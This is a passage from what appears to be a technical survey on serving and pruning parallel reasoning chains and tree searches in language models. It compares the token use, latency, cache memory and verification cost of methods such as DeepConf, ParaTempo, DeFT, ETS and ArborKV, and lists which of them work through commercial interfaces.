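With the Qwen model, the early-stopping vote used less than half as many tokens as the plain vote but took longer, because each group had to finish before the next could start. DeepConf also has to wait for finished chains before it can set its threshold.

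Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepConf's delay to this kind of sequential control, and they count all of its tokens as sequential. That count cannot be literally right, because 101,000 tokens would take more than 12 minutes at the speed of a single chain, about 137 tokens per second. Some chains must have run in parallel. The aggressive version used about as many tokens in less than half the time, though it was much less accurate than ParaTempo (65.0% against 83.3%). The timings probably reflect the implementation as well as the method.

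Parallel-Probe compares all chains at the same point in their reasoning, so faster chains must wait at checkpoints for slower ones. ParaTempo decides about each chain separately. With the Qwen model, it used almost the same number of tokens as Parallel-Probe and took 11% less time. With GPT-OSS-20B, it used more tokens and was slightly slower.

Pruning accounts for a modest part of ParaTempo's speed. On a 2025 competition, it cut the Qwen model's time per problem by 12%, from 233 seconds to 206, and its token use by 7%.

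Chains also have to wait when their growing caches fill the processor's memory. The server then pauses some chains and deletes their caches or moves them elsewhere. When another chain finishes, the server rebuilds a paused chain's cache and resumes that chain. *Hidden States as Early Signals* reports that waiting took about 40% of the total time and decoding 59%. Under these conditions, pruning can cut running time by a larger share than it cuts tokens, because stopping one chain frees memory for another.

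Fork-Think, which starts all its chains from one shared opening, also saved more time than tokens. On the 2025 AIME, Al-Khalili and colleagues measured these reductions relative to independent chains:

| Model | H100 processors | Fewer tokens | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 27% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 2 | 14% | 57% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 2 | 7% | 52% |

The server needs to store the shared opening only once, but the opening is probably too small a part of each chain to explain a halving of the time. The team leaves the difference between one and two processors to future work.

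### Serving a tree

A tree search is harder to batch than independent chains because it moves between branches of different lengths. Ding and colleagues counted an average of 37 such switches per problem in ordinary tree search on Math500. Their system, DPTS, fills shorter branches with blank entries so that it can process them alongside longer ones. A 200-token branch processed beside a 1,000-token branch needs 800 blanks, which take up memory without adding text. DPTS also adjusts the number of parallel branches to the available memory, since running out would end the search.

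Tree-aware software can save some of the extra time a tree takes. Yao and colleagues compared a single chain with a tree on the task of sorting 128 numbers. The chain had 525 tokens and took 21 seconds. The tree had 38,315 tokens, 73 times as many, and took 430 seconds, about 20 times as long.

DeFT reads the cache of a shared opening once for all the branches that need it, whereas ordinary software reads it again for each branch. This reduced the cache data read during the sorting task from 60 to 12 terabytes, and the time fell to 95 seconds. An earlier tree-aware method also read 12 terabytes but took 381 seconds. Most of DeFT's advantage must therefore come from its other changes, such as dividing the work evenly across the processor and not writing intermediate results to memory.

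The fourfold speedup over that earlier method is not typical. In DeFT's main tests, decoding was only 1.1 times as fast as with existing software for multi-step reasoning tasks, and 2.2 times as fast for speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens at once.

The choice of branches also affects speed. *ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared three tree searches of the same width that used similar amounts of arithmetic and numbers of model calls. REBASE took much longer than the other two. It keeps a more varied set of branches, which improves accuracy but leaves less cache to share.

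A program that wants to save memory therefore cannot judge each branch in isolation. Suppose that branches A and B share their first four steps and differ only in the fifth, while branch C has five steps of its own. Dropping B frees the cache of one step, and dropping C frees five. But C may also be the only branch with a different idea. ETS weighs these considerations by choosing the set of branches S that maximizes

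w(S) − λ₁ · n(S) + λ₂ · c(S)

Here w(S) is the share of the total score held by the kept branches, n(S) is the share of the tree's nodes they need, and c(S) is the share of distinct ideas they cover. A small model finds the distinct ideas by grouping steps with similar meanings. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much saving memory and keeping variety count, respectively.

With a 34-billion-parameter model on MATH500, ETS used 1.8 times less cache than REBASE and solved problems 1.4 times as fast. Its accuracy was 52.8%, against 52.0% for REBASE. The team chose the strongest memory penalty that lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, which partly explains why accuracy didn't fall. The speedup is also measured against REBASE, which shared the least cache of the searches compared. Ordinary beam search shares more but is less accurate.

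*ArborKV* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can free memory by suspending a doubtful branch instead of pruning it. The system keeps the text of every branch but deletes part of the cache for branches that the search is not extending. If the search returns to one of these branches, the server rebuilds the missing cache in one prefill pass, which is much faster than generating the text again.

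They tested the system on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With the full cache, a search with 256 expansions ran out of memory. With a quarter of the cache, it finished in 38 seconds and reached 78.4% accuracy. In a smaller search, which could also run with the full cache, the cost in accuracy is visible:

| Cache kept, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.1% | 56.4% |
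| Half | 77.8% | 49.1% |
| A quarter | 70.2% | 44.8% |

Chen and colleagues describe a fourfold memory reduction with accuracy close to that of the full cache, but at equal search size, accuracy was about ten points lower with the quarter-size cache. Completely rebuilding the cache should leave the model's output unchanged, so the drop suggests that the model often continued with part of its cache missing. The memory figures are also puzzling, because the paper gives a peak of 5.5 GB for all allocated memory, while the model's weights alone should take about 16 GB at the stated precision.

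Results like these depend heavily on the hardware, the software and the mix of requests. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) therefore recommends reporting total throughput, memory use, how often the server finds reusable cache, and the delay of the slowest requests. The speed of a single request can be misleading, because a search that finishes quickly on an idle server may slow down other requests on a busy one.

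### The time a check takes

Judging branches adds its own delay. Bi and colleagues timed one check of 2,048-token openings with a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 processor:

| Signal | Time per check | Added to total time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tokens (STOP) | 0.20 s | 0.59% |
| Text similarity | 0.38 s | 0.93% |
| Separate judge | 1.13 s | 3.37% |

STOP is fast because it reuses the chains' cache and processes only a few extra tokens. A separate judge has no such cache and must process the whole opening of each chain. Text similarity requires comparing pairs of chains, and 64 chains form 2,016 pairs.

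All three delays are small for a single check, but a tree search may need a check after every step. The percentages for STOP and the judge imply a total running time of about 34 seconds. If each check took as long as in this test, 20 checks would add 4 seconds with STOP and about 23 seconds with the judge. Checks on shorter text would be faster, but the search usually has to wait for each result before continuing.

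One remedy is to extend branches before their scores arrive, at the risk of generating text that is then discarded. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) combines this with scoring thoughts in batches. It reports that two process reward models reached nearly full speed only at about 2,048 input tokens, so scoring one short thought at a time leaves most of their capacity unused. The system collects thoughts until the batch is large enough or all the children of a node are complete, since waiting longer at that point would delay the search.

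### Which signals a user can reach

All these measurements come from models that the researchers ran themselves. A person who uses a model through a company's interface can prune only with the signals and controls that the interface provides. The methods differ in how much they need:

| Method | Access it requires |
|---|---|
| Tree or graph of thoughts with written evaluations | Prompts and finished replies |
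| Text similarity or a separate judge, during a chain | The raw reasoning text as the model writes it |
| DeepConf | Probabilities of the most likely tokens throughout the reasoning, and a way to stop a chain |
| ParaTempo | A way to interrupt a chain, force an answer, read its probabilities and resume |
| Fork-Think | Token probabilities, and a way to continue from a chosen point in the reasoning |
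| STOP, DST and other predictors that read hidden states | The model's internal numbers, and for STOP also added weights |

An interface that returns only text rules out the last four rows. If it also hides the reasoning, it rules out the second row. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought when it introduced o1 in 2024, and showed users a model-written summary instead. A judge could read the summary, but it may omit the error that matters, and a program cannot resume the original chain from it.

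The method in the first row works with any model that accepts prompts, as do self-consistency and best-of-N, but the program can then prune only between calls. A reasoning model may generate thousands of hidden tokens in one call, and rejecting the resulting thought does not recover the compute used to generate them. For such models, it may be more practical to stop sampling once enough answers agree.

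Trees repeat much of their prompt text, so their cost also depends on the price of cached tokens. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, and 80% of the prompt tokens came from the cache, the roughly 20,000 prompt tokens per game in Lin and colleagues' rerun of the Game of 24 would cost as much as about 5,600 at the normal price. The discount would make trees cheaper relative to independent chains, which repeat far less text, but it would not reduce the cost of generated tokens.

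Companies reveal little about how their products search. Google's announcement of Gemini's Deep Think mode does not explain whether a program scores the parallel lines of reasoning partway through or drops any of them. OpenAI's exam results for o1 show that the company sampled many chains in its tests, but not whether the product does so when answering users.
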